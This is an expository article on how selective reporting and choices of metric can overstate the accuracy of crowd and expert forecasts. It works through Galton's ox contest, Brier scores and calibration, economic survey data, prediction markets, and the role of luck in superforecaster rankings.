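# Selective attention and the apparent accuracy of expert crowds: do published forecasts and surveys overstate how well experts predict AI progress?

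## What does it mean for a group of forecasters to be accurate?

Much of what the public hears from experts about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from groups. Organisations survey AI researchers about when machines will reach some milestone, or run tournaments in which people put probabilities on future events. They then publish one figure for the group, called a crowd forecast, which is usually the mean or median of the answers. Many researchers hold that crowd forecasts tend to be more accurate than the individual forecasts behind them, an idea called the wisdom of crowds, and the literature on it contains many striking successes. Some suspect that it contains so many partly because people retell the successes and pass over the rest. Selective attention means giving prominence in this way to the forecasts, forecasters or contests that went well, so that accuracy looks higher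 than it is.

How accurate a set of forecasts was is a separate question from whether the published record makes them look better or worse than they were. If everybody reports a bad forecast in full, there is no selective attention, and even a good forecast can be oversold. Both questions depend on what "accurate" means, and people use the word for several different things.

### An ox at Plymouth

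Discussions of crowd accuracy usually start with a livestock exhibition in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards afterwards and analysed them in *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907). He discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and found that the median, or middle guess, of the remaining 787 was 1,207 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the median was 0.8% too high.

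Those figures contain small slips. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's working papers and found that the middle guess was really 1,208 pounds and the ox 1,197, an error of 0.9%. A correspondent had meanwhile asked about the mean, which Galton (1907) supplied in *Ballot Box*, a reply in the same journal: 1,197 pounds. Against the corrected weight the mean had no error at all, and only one of the 787 entrants did as well. (The old figures have proved durable. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, still give 1,207 and 1,198.)

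It is less clear how much credit the crowd deserves for this. By Wallis's figures, the middle half of the guesses ran from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds, so about half of the entrants came within roughly 3% of the true weight on their own. One reader, F. H. Perry-Coste, objected at the time that most people who entered such competitions were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle, and that Galton had therefore measured the judgment of experts rather than the general public. Galton believed that many were amateurs but admitted he had no facts to test this.

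### Close to the truth, better than the members, better than a simple rule

Calling a crowd accurate can mean that its forecast was close to the truth, that it beat most of the crowd's own members, or that it beat a baseline, which is a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". The ox crowd did so well on the first two measures that these claims are easy to confuse.

A crowd's accuracy can look different depending on whether it is judged by the size of its error or by comparison with its members. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, observe that some researchers judge a crowd only by its rank among the individual forecasters, while others focus on the size of its error and pay little attention to rank. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, also compare the crowd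 with its members, and call it wise if its expected squared error is no larger than that of a member chosen at random. When they applied this definition to an earlier study of sports betting, they found that a crowd of biased bettors was wise in this sense even though it was not especially accurate.

The forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, distinguishes accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to an unskilled reference such as chance, the latest observation or the long-run average. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will be highly accurate, but anyone could make it. Galton reported no baseline for the crowd's estimate of the ox's weight, though the average dressed weight of earlier show animals would have served, so his result doesn't show how skilful the crowd was.

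### What follows from arithmetic alone

Some of these claims hold regardless of what the forecasters know, so they are not evidence of insight. For example, a group's median forecast is always at least as close to the truth as half of its members' forecasts, even if they all guess blindly. If the truth lies above the median, every member at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those members make up at least half of the group. If the truth lies below the median, the same reasoning applies to the members at or above it.

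The mean has a different guarantee. Write x for a member's forecast, m for the mean of all the forecasts and T for the outcome. Each member's error, x − T, is the sum of two parts: the member's distance from the mean, x − m, and the mean's own error, m − T. Square this and average over the members. The cross term vanishes, because distances from the mean add up to zero, and what remains, after rearranging, is

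(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. This is the diversity prediction theorem, associated with the social scientist Scott Page. Since variance is never negative, the mean forecast's squared error can't exceed the individual forecasts' average squared error.

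That may mean little, as a small example shows. Five experts predict when a machine will arrive: 2027, 2029, 2030, 2034 and 2045. Their median is 2030 and their mean is 2033, but the machine arrives in 2026.

| Forecast | Miss in years | Squared miss | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| 2029 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 2030 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 2034 | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| 2045 | 19 | 361 | 144 |
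| Average | 7 | 90.2 | 41.2 |

The median misses by 4 years and the mean by 7. The identity holds, since 7² = 49 = 90.2 − 41.2. Measured in years, the mean is no better than the average expert, who also misses by 7, because every expert was too late and there were no early guesses to offset the late ones. The mean's squared error of 49 is well below the experts' average of 90.2 only because squaring gives extra weight to the large miss of the 2045 forecast. Three of the five experts beat the mean. A crude trend line that pointed to 2028 would have beaten both the mean and the median.

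If the machine instead arrives in 2031 and the five forecasts stay the same, the average individual miss falls to 4.8 years, but the mean misses by only 2 and the median by 1. This happens because the truth now lies between the forecasts, which *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls bracketing. When two judges' estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, the error of their average is always smaller than their average error. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether the outcome will fall between them, since their spread is 41.2 in both cases. This matters a good deal for a subject like AI, where a whole field may err in the same direction.

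A more diverse group is not necessarily more accurate, though readers of the theorem sometimes conclude that it must be because the spread is subtracted. Reia and Fontanari (2020) explain in *Wisdom of crowds* that the spread and the average individual error cannot vary independently. In the earlier example of an arrival in 2026, replacing the forecast of 2045 with 2035 reduces the spread from 41.2 to 9.2, but it also reduces the mean's error from 7 years to 5. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the same objection to Page's own use of the result. The theorem also does not imply that the mean beats most members. In one economic forecast that Reia and Fontanari describe, about 85% of the individuals did better than the mean.

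The choice between mean and median depends partly on how much outliers should count. If the most cautious of the five experts had said 2100 instead of 2045, the mean would have moved to 2044 and the median would have stayed at 2030. Dietrich and List note that the median minimises the total distance to the individual forecasts, while the mean minimises the total squared distance. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better in data from forecasting tournaments, although the mean was closer in Galton's contest to guess the weight of an ox.

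### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single probability is hard to call right or wrong. The commonest measure comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives rain 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Over five such days, four of them wet, the Brier score is the average, 0.16. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 regardless of what happens, a reference point that *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, uses too. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so the scores in the 1950 paper are double those on today's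 scale.)

A Brier score has to be compared with a baseline. In Brier's own example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecaster scored 0.095 on today's scale. Answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so this forecaster plainly knew something. In *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, Maheshwari and Goel computed an average score of 0.091 for the crowd on 1,793 questions from Metaculus, a website where users forecast public events. That score is about as good, but whether it is impressive depends on how hard the questions were. On a set of questions of which one in ten comes true, a person who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without being able to tell one question from another.

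Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80% or more, which is overconfidence. Maheshwari and Goel found a similar error at lower probabilities on Metaculus, where events to which the crowd gave about a 40% chance happened only around 20% of the time. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days will be wet. Brier recognized this and noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1.

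Metaculus publishes a baseline score, which compares a forecaster with a fixed standard, and a peer score, which compares the forecaster with others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formulas. For an event that happens, the baseline score is 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability the forecaster gave it, so a forecast of 50% earns zero. The peer score is 100 times the natural logarithm of p divided by the geometric mean of everyone else's probabilities. If one forecaster gave the event 40% and all the others gave it 20%, that forecaster's peer score is about +69 and baseline score about −32. The forecaster did better than the others but worse than someone who forecast 50%, so a profile that mentioned only the peer score would be true but misleading.

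### Where selection can enter

Selective attention is most obvious in contests. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked 139 students to guess both the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The crowd missed the length by 1.8% and the page count by 28.4%, and the first result is more likely to appear in a popular book. Nobre and Fontanari suspect that the crowd's reputation rests on this kind of selection, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) partly agrees. Galton had asked the larger cattle shows to keep their cards so that statisticians could examine other contests.

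Selection can also work on people. Among a thousand forecasters who answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one will get all ten right, and a reporter who interviews only that one may mistake luck for skill. Bold forecasts make this problem worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who picks one winner in an evenly balanced election and bases every other political forecast on that result. This strategy fails completely half the time but earns an excellent score the other half, so the forecaster is much more likely to rank first than someone who reports the uncertainty honestly. Forecasters who come top in this way tend to fall back towards the average in the next round, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

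A grader can score only resolved questions, those whose outcome has been settled under their stated rules, and these may not be representative of the rest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in a test set of resolved questions assembled in 2025, the only possible answer was "no". Questions like "Will it happen by 2040?" have the opposite bias, because before 2040 only a "yes" can normally be final. Statisticians use the term censoring when some outcomes, and therefore some errors, are not yet known on the grading date. If the machine in the earlier example had still not arrived at the end of 2028, a grader would know that the expert who said 2027 was wrong, but not yet how wrong the other four were. The problem is acute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine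 that can match people across most mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that nobody can check forecasters' calibration on AGI directly, and that their accuracy has to be assessed on intermediate questions that do resolve.

Even when a record includes every contest, forecaster and question, someone still chooses which results to report. Galton chose the median on principle, because a majority would vote down any other figure as too high or too low. James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with the same ox but used the mean, which happened to be closer, and called the crowd's judgment "essentially perfect" (quoted in Wallis). The same choice arises with the five experts. After the arrival in 2026, a supporter could report that their median was off by only four years, or that averaging cut the squared error by nearly half.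 A critic could report that the mean was seven years late and less accurate than most of the experts, or report only the forecast of 2045.

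## How accurate are expert groups when every contest is counted?

Researchers can avoid selective reporting by finding an archive of every forecast a group made, recorded before anyone knew the outcomes, and scoring all of them. José Fontanari, a physicist at the University of São Paulo, and two colleagues have done this, after a first round of experiments on students. They conclude that averaging experts' forecasts helps less than people think, and that selective attention is the most likely reason for the crowd's reputation for accuracy. The first conclusion holds up well, but the second goes further than their evidence supports.

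### A jar, a strip of paper and a book

The argument started with guessing games. Nobre and Fontanari showed 105 students the paper strip, the book and a transparent jar of candies, and offered the jar to whoever best guessed the number of candies inside.

| Contest | True value | Crowd's mean | Crowd's error | Share of members the crowd beat | Best single guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candies in a jar | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 70% | 630 |
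| Length of a paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 85% | 22.5 cm |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 63% | 800 |

If only the strip result had been published, readers would believe that a crowd of students can be trusted to within 2%, when the average error over the three contests was 15.6%. They would also wrongly conclude that larger crowds are always more accurate. Nobre and Fontanari drew thousands of random subgroups from the guesses and checked how often a subgroup's mean fell within 5% of the true value. Larger subgroups did better on the strip, but for the candies the best size was five, and even groups of five succeeded only 14% of the time. Groups of twenty or more did worse on the candies than a single student picked at random, because a large subgroup's mean is usually close to the full crowd's mean of 531, which was far too low, while a small subgroup's mean is sometimes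 high enough to be right by chance.

The crowd beat most of its members in all three games, so hiding the two failures would have misled readers much more about how accurate the crowd was than about its rank among its members. Three games are too few to show how often crowds succeed.

### Fifty years of economic forecasts

Fontanari used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, to get a larger sample. Every quarter since 1968, a panel of economists has forecast quantities such as output, unemployment and corporate profits for the current quarter and each of the next four. About 35 economists take part on average, and they don't see one another's answers. The database includes the quarters when the panel forecast badly, which makes it close to ideal for measuring accuracy without selection.

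Reia and Fontanari scored almost 10,000 of these contests. The mean forecast beat every economist on the panel in fewer than 2% of them, and it beat most of the panel in fewer than 70%. Forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP) in current prices were about three times as accurate for the current quarter as for a year ahead, so reporting only the short-range results would make the same economists look much better. The crowd's error also tended to be larger when the economists disagreed more.

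Siqueira Neto and Fontanari then extended the count to 15,455 contests on 20 economic indicators. They measured each error as a percentage of the true value and added a baseline, an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, which is a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own recent behaviour. They refitted the model to the previous 12 quarters before each forecast, which reduced that comparison to 13,893 contests.

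| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The economist who came closest in each contest | 15% |
| The crowd (mean or median) | about 20% |
| An economist picked at random | 22% |
| ARIMA model | 31% |

On average, combining about 35 expert opinions reduced the error from 22% to about 20%. The economists clearly knew things that the ARIMA formula didn't capture, since it did better than the average economist in only 35% of contests and better than the crowd in 28%. Individual economists already had most of the crowd's lead over the formula, and averaging added a little more.

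The baseline was weak. The model was fitted to only twelve numbers, and economists forecasting the current quarter can use monthly figures and news that were not in its data. In the comparison with ARIMA, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also scored the crowd by its mean or its median, whichever turned out to be closer, and nobody could have known in advance which to choose. They report that this hardly matters, because the two were nearly always close together, and the median beat the mean in 50.4% of contests.

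### Do the experts' errors cancel?

A popular explanation of crowd wisdom is that individual errors scatter evenly around the truth, so high guesses offset low ones. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari tested this by measuring how lopsided each set of forecasts was. They reasoned that lopsided sets should produce larger crowd errors because individual errors would cancel less well. They found almost no relationship between lopsidedness and crowd error (a correlation of 0.03) and concluded that the popular explanation was wrong.

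The test is weaker than it looks, because the shape of a set of guesses doesn't determine whether their mean is right. If the truth is 20, the guesses 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 are very lopsided, but their mean is exactly right because the errors cancel. A symmetrical set such as 9, 10 and 11 has a mean of 10, which is only half the true value.

Reia and Fontanari had already run a better test. They replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses were scattered around the true value. These simulated crowds beat most of their members in practically every contest, while the real crowd did so less than 70% of the time.

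The average errors support the same conclusion. If 35 economists made independent errors centred on the truth, the error of their mean would be smaller than a typical individual error by a factor of roughly the square root of 35, or about six. An individual error of 22% would shrink to less than 4%. Even with eight economists, the smallest panel in the data, it would shrink to about 8%. The actual error of the mean was 20%, so most of the error must have been common to the whole panel, and averaging can't remove common errors. Economists who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes because they read the same statistics and learn from the same textbooks.

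### Does the crowd owe its fame to selection?

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari argue that a crowd only slightly more accurate than a random member hardly deserves its reputation, and that selective attention is the most likely explanation for the remarkable accuracy other writers report. A direct test would have to list the contests people have run, note which were published or retold in popular books, and compare their errors with those of the rest. None of the three papers does this. They compare a handful of famous stories, with errors around 1%, with an archive of economic forecasts that has an average error of 20%.

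That contrast has other possible causes. The famous contests may have been easier, since guessing the weight of an ox in plain view is a different task from forecasting corporate profits a year ahead. Some of the crowds' reputation may also rest on what arithmetic guarantees for any median or mean, and writers who call a crowd wise on those grounds don't need to hide any failures.

The average error of 20% is also not typical of most contests. The crowd came within 5% of the true value in 58% of contests and missed by more than 10% in 28%. The 72% of contests with errors of 10% or less therefore contribute at most 4.3 percentage points to the average, and the other 28% account for more than three quarters of it. In about 3% of contests, the crowd's error exceeded 100%.

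Errors of that size often come from measuring error as a percentage of the true value. If the crowd forecasts inflation of 0.3% and the true figure is 0.1%, the miss is economically trivial but counts as a 200% error. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari had to drop ten contests in which the true value was zero, because the percentage error would have been infinite. Percentage error can also make forecasts look better than they are. If the crowd expects an economy of 20,000 billion dollars to reach 20,400 billion and it reaches only 20,200 billion, the error is 1% of GDP, but the crowd has predicted twice the growth that occurred. Counting the contests in which the crowd beats another method, as it beat ARIMA in 72% of cases, avoids this problem.

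The 15,455 contests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Each true value normally appears five times, once for each forecasting horizon, so the contests involve only about 3,100 separate outcomes. Many of those outcomes are related. Output in current prices, output adjusted for inflation and consumer spending tend to fall together in a recession, and one surprise can spoil dozens of forecasts at once. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari call the contests independent and put a margin of one percentage point on their averages. That margin is too narrow if they calculated it as though every contest were separate evidence.

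They emphasize that the crowd rarely beat everybody, which happened in 1.5% of contests for the mean and 2.6% for the median, but in a panel of 35 equally good economists each would win only about 3% of the time. A crowd forecast of the same quality, entered as a thirty-sixth competitor, would do about as well. Larger panels make outright victory harder even for an excellent crowd forecast, because the guesses lie closer together and one of them is more likely to land nearer the truth. The winners' average error of 15% is also a weak standard, because nobody can identify the winner until the outcome is known. A person deciding in advance whom to trust could have had the crowd's average error of 20% or a random economist's 22%, but not 15%.

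Even so, the archive shows how much selection could exaggerate the crowd's accuracy. A writer who described only the contests in which the crowd came within 5% of the truth would leave out 42% of all contests and report an average error below 5%, when the average across all contests is about 20%. If a crowd meets this standard 58% of the time, a contest picked at random will probably be a success. But ten contests picked at random would all be successes only about once in 230 tries, so a book with ten successes and no failures ought to raise suspicion. The Fontanari papers therefore make selection a plausible explanation for the crowd's reputation, but they don't measure how much selection contributed to it.

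*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* partly accepts the critique and takes it as a reason to study who is in the crowd and how their answers are combined, since the economic results concern only the mean and the median. In its experiment, 15 large language models gave probabilities for 254 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Manifold. Two statistical methods used 160 earlier questions to learn how to weight the models. On the 94 later questions, both methods earned better Brier scores than simple averaging and the best single model, which is a stronger result than the economists' crowd usually achieved.

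The same experiment also shows how a forecasting record can overstate skill. Some of the earlier questions had been settled before the models' training ended, so a model could have learned the answers. The leading models' apparent advantage over small ones was 35.8% with those questions included, but only 8.9% on the later questions alone. Manifold's prices remained more accurate than the models.

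### A million resolved forecasts

In October 2026, psychologists at Tel Aviv University, led by Michael Gilead, published a much larger count in the journal *PNAS*. It covered 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on four platforms. On Polymarket and Kalshi people trade contracts for real money, on Manifold they use play money, and on Metaculus they state probabilities without trading. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and sells for 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, according to the paper's abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in full in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

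There were exceptions in some important subjects. According to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. Technology is one of the study's twelve domains, and neither the abstract nor the news report gives a separate result for AI. An average for technology could hide errors in the opposite direction on AI questions. Still, the result suggests that technological events happened less often than the crowd expected.

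The study's wording became more cautious between preprint and publication. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, ended by suggesting that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed", and mentioned systematic biases only in passing. The published abstract places the biases in "highly consequential areas" and adds that the platforms can't provide certainty about single events. Tabarrok's summary omits the biases, although the passage quoted below it includes them. NEWSru.co.il devotes a paragraph to them. A reader's impression of the study could depend on which account they read, even though the study itself included both successes and failures.

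A crowd can be well calibrated overall even if it is poorly calibrated on every subject. For example, a crowd might give a 60% chance to each of 500 events about conflicts and 500 about elections. If 50% of the conflict events and 70% of the election events happen, the crowd is off by ten points on both subjects, but 600 of the 1,000 events happen, so its overall record looks perfect. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration on Kalshi varies by subject, by the time remaining before the outcome, and by the combination of the two. A single figure for the whole platform is therefore a poor guide to calibration on any one kind of question.

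What people bet on also matters. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* reports that roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sport, and over 80% of that on Polymarket goes on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. These are shares of money, not of contracts, but they suggest that a count of everything on these sites may differ greatly from a count of questions about science or AI. The million forecasts are also not a million independent tests, for much the same reason as with the economists. For example, ten contracts on whether a share price will pass ten different levels by Friday all depend on one price.

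Counting every resolved contract avoids selecting the successful forecasts afterwards, but some contracts never resolve. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that its data omit markets that the site voided or delisted. If badly calibrated markets are more likely to be voided or delisted, the remaining markets will look better calibrated than the full set. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the effect may be small.

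### Why good calibration can go with large errors

Gilead's team and Fontanari's can both be right, because they measured different things. The economists gave single numbers without probabilities, so we can measure their error but not their calibration. Probability forecasts can be perfectly calibrated even when each one is far from the outcome. If events given a 70% chance happen exactly 70% of the time, each forecast is 0.3 or 0.7 away from the outcome, and the average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, which isn't much worse.

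Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected to the enthusiasm for the *PNAS* study on these grounds. In a sport without draws, a market that gives one team a 100% chance in every game and is wrong in 1% of games is slightly less well calibrated than one that gives every team a 50% chance, but it is far more useful.

The Brier score can be split into parts that keep these properties separate. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Call that probability p, the share of events in the group that happened o, and the share of all events that happened b. Then

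Brier score = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

where each group counts in proportion to its size. The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures how well the forecaster separated events that were likely to happen from events that weren't, and it lowers the score. The last term depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen. For games in which the home team wins half the time, the last term is 0.25, and three forecasters might compare as follows.

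| Forecasts for the home team | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% in half the games and 20% in the rest, with wins at those rates | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% in half the games and 0% in the rest, wrong once in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.01 |

A test of calibration alone would rank the third forecaster last. It couldn't tell the first two apart.

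Real markets show the same pattern. A student study, Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, found Brier scores of about 0.2 for professional basketball games and about 0.02 for elections. The basketball forecasts were not necessarily worse, since individual games are hard to call and even good forecasts often give probabilities between 30% and 70%. In the *PNAS* study, as NEWSru.co.il describes it, the forecasts were already well calibrated when only a quarter of a contract's life had passed (the formula's first component was small). They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because traders got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not (the second component grew). A crowd that is well calibrated years ahead may therefore still know little about which events will happen.

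### Better than what?

A crowd can be well calibrated and have a low Brier score without beating a simple rule, and the evidence on whether prediction markets do so is mixed. Decker compared market prices with other available forecasts and found that the markets consistently did better, except against sports betting, which is itself a market. In geopolitics, the markets beat ViEWS, a system that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Markets with more money in them were not systematically more accurate.

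*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) provides a counterexample. People who bet on outbreaks choose to take part and usually have no training in epidemiology, whereas the Philadelphia survey recruits economists to forecast the economy. The economists beat their baseline by a good margin, but the bettors did worse than theirs, so a crowd's success on one subject is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

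## How much of a top forecaster's record is luck?

The economists who came closest in each contest of the Philadelphia survey had an average error of 15%, compared with 22% for an economist picked at random. But someone would have come first even if nobody on the panel had known anything. A ranking is useful only if the top forecasters keep some of their lead the next time, and how much they keep depends on how much of that lead came from skill.

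### Why winners fall back

Suppose that a large group forecasts the same questions. Rescale the scores so that higher is better, the average is 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster with a standardised score of 1 has done better than about 84% of the group. Each score x is the sum of two parts:

x = s + e

Here s is skill, which the forecaster takes along to the next contest. Luck, e, averages zero, has nothing to do with skill and is different every time. The variance of the scores is then the variance of skill plus the variance of luck, and the reliability of the scores, r, is the share that comes from skill:

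r = var(s) / [var(s) + var(e)]

A forecaster's scores in two contests, s + e₁ and s + e₂, have only s in common, so their covariance is var(s). The best straight-line prediction of the second score is the first score times this covariance, divided by the variance of the first score. That gives

expected next score = r × x

The leaders keep their whole lead if scores are all skill (r = 1) and can expect to be average next time if scores are all luck (r = 0). In between, they keep only part of their lead, which produces regression to the mean. This happens even when the leaders are as skilled as before, because they reached the top partly through good luck, which doesn't carry over. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most.

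In a contest with about a dozen questions and 421 entrants, the size of a 2025 survey by AI Digest, the best standardised score will be about 3.0 on average even if every entrant guesses blindly. A single entrant would score that well only about once in 740 tries, so the winner will look highly skilled. If the reliability is 0.2, the best score is still about 3.0, but the winner's expected next score is 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, because the other 2.4 was luck. The winner is still more likely to do well next time than a random entrant, but about 140 of the other 420 can be expected to beat the winner.

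The top score tends to be higher when more forecasters compete. The best of ten scores averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5 and the best of a thousand 3.2. The winner's expected skill rises as well, but if the scores have a reliability of 0.2, four fifths of each increase is luck.

Luck matters more for people who make bold forecasts, so when they rank at the top, their later accuracy tends to fall further. The analysis above assumes instead that luck matters equally for everyone.

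### More questions, less luck

Luck averages out over many questions and skill doesn't. With twelve questions and a reliability of 0.2, luck contributes four times as much variance as skill. On a single question it would contribute 48 times as much, because averaging over twelve unrelated questions divides the variance of luck by twelve. With k questions the ratio is 48/k, so

r = k / (k + 48)

| Questions | Reliability | Expected next score of a winner who scored 3.0 |
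|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| 192 | 0.80 | 2.4 |

The next contest has as many questions as the first. The figure of 48 is specific to this example, and it would be smaller in a subject where skill matters more.

The formula holds only for unrelated questions. If the twelve questions came in three groups of four, and the questions within each group always turned out the same way, they would provide only as much information as three questions. The reliability would be 3/51, or about 0.06, and the winner's expected next score would be less than 0.2. Questions about AI are often related in this way because one strong new model can settle several at once.

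### The superforecasters

The best evidence that some people really are better at forecasting comes from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The agency wrote questions about world politics and economics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, and university teams competed to answer them. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

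After the first year, the project named its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, compared them with everyone else on the second year's 114 new questions, so the scores used to select the superforecasters did not count towards their results. The project used Brier's original scale, on which lower is better and a 50% answer to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In a question's first week, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 and ordinary teams about 0.39. In its last week, the averages were 0.07 and 0.16.

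Mellers and her colleagues saw no regression to the mean. A later article, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, describes the superforecasters as "defying expectations of regression toward the mean 2 years in a row". Read literally, that would mean a reliability of 1, with no luck in the first year's scores. A likelier explanation is that the superforecasters were less lucky in later years, but other improvements offset the loss. The project's experiments had shown that putting randomly chosen people in teams makes them more accurate. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. All 60 joined elite teams, leaving no comparison group of equally good forecasters who didn't, so we can't tell how far their accuracy would have fallen without the teams.

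Other accounts of the same project report less dramatic results. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which draws on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports a correlation of 0.65 between all forecasters' performance in one year and the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. In an accompanying blog post, AI Impacts notes "some regression to the mean".

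These two figures fit together only if the elite teams helped, or if the very best forecasters were more consistent than the rest. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65 from year to year, only about 27% of the people in the top 2% one year should be there again the next. (This takes the 70% to mean staying in the top 2%. The title itself was easier to keep, since superforecasters lost it only by dropping out or asking to leave.)

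*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports a cleaner test that leaves out the superforecasters. It followed 743 people who had taken part in both years. After 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far and compared them on the remaining 174. People chose which questions to answer, so the researchers standardised scores within each question to stop anyone gaining from easy ones. Although the forecasters had answered only about 15 questions each when they were picked, the two groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart for the rest of the tournament, nearly twice the standard deviation of forecasters' overall averages (0.29).

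So the early rankings picked up lasting differences, but not all of them were differences in talent. Some forecasters had received training or worked in teams, and those advantages lasted too. A group of reliably poor forecasters could also account for much of the gap, since overall averages ranged from 0.57 better than the mean to 1.32 worse.

### How reliable are forecasting scores?

In the simple model, reliability equals the correlation between forecasters' scores in two similar contests, so it is easy to estimate. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected such correlations from the Good Judgment Project and a later US government tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

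| Forecasters | Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters working alone | Random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
| 547 paid online workers, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | Two sets of questions | 0.54 |
| 326 volunteers, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | Two sets of questions | 0.36 |
| Good Judgment Project forecasters stating probabilities | Rank in one season and the next | 0.37 and 0.44 |
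| Good Judgment Project forecasters trading in markets | Rank in one season and the next | 0.25 and 0.18 |

The highest correlation comes from comparing different questions in the same seasons, so someone who had plenty of free time that year would do well on both sets of questions. Comparisons between seasons are more relevant to readers of rankings. Their correlations are much lower, although they somewhat understate reliability because they omit the forecasters promoted to the elite teams. Rankings by market earnings are the least reliable, probably because one large bet can decide a trader's season.

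These results also give a rough estimate of the reliability of scores based on a dozen questions. Each half in the first row had about 21 questions, so a correlation of 0.75 implies a reliability of about 0.6 for twelve, using the formula above with a smaller number in place of 48. A correlation of 0.4 between seasons, with about 65 questions answered in each, implies a reliability of only about 0.1. The 0.2 in the worked example is therefore on the low side of a wide range.

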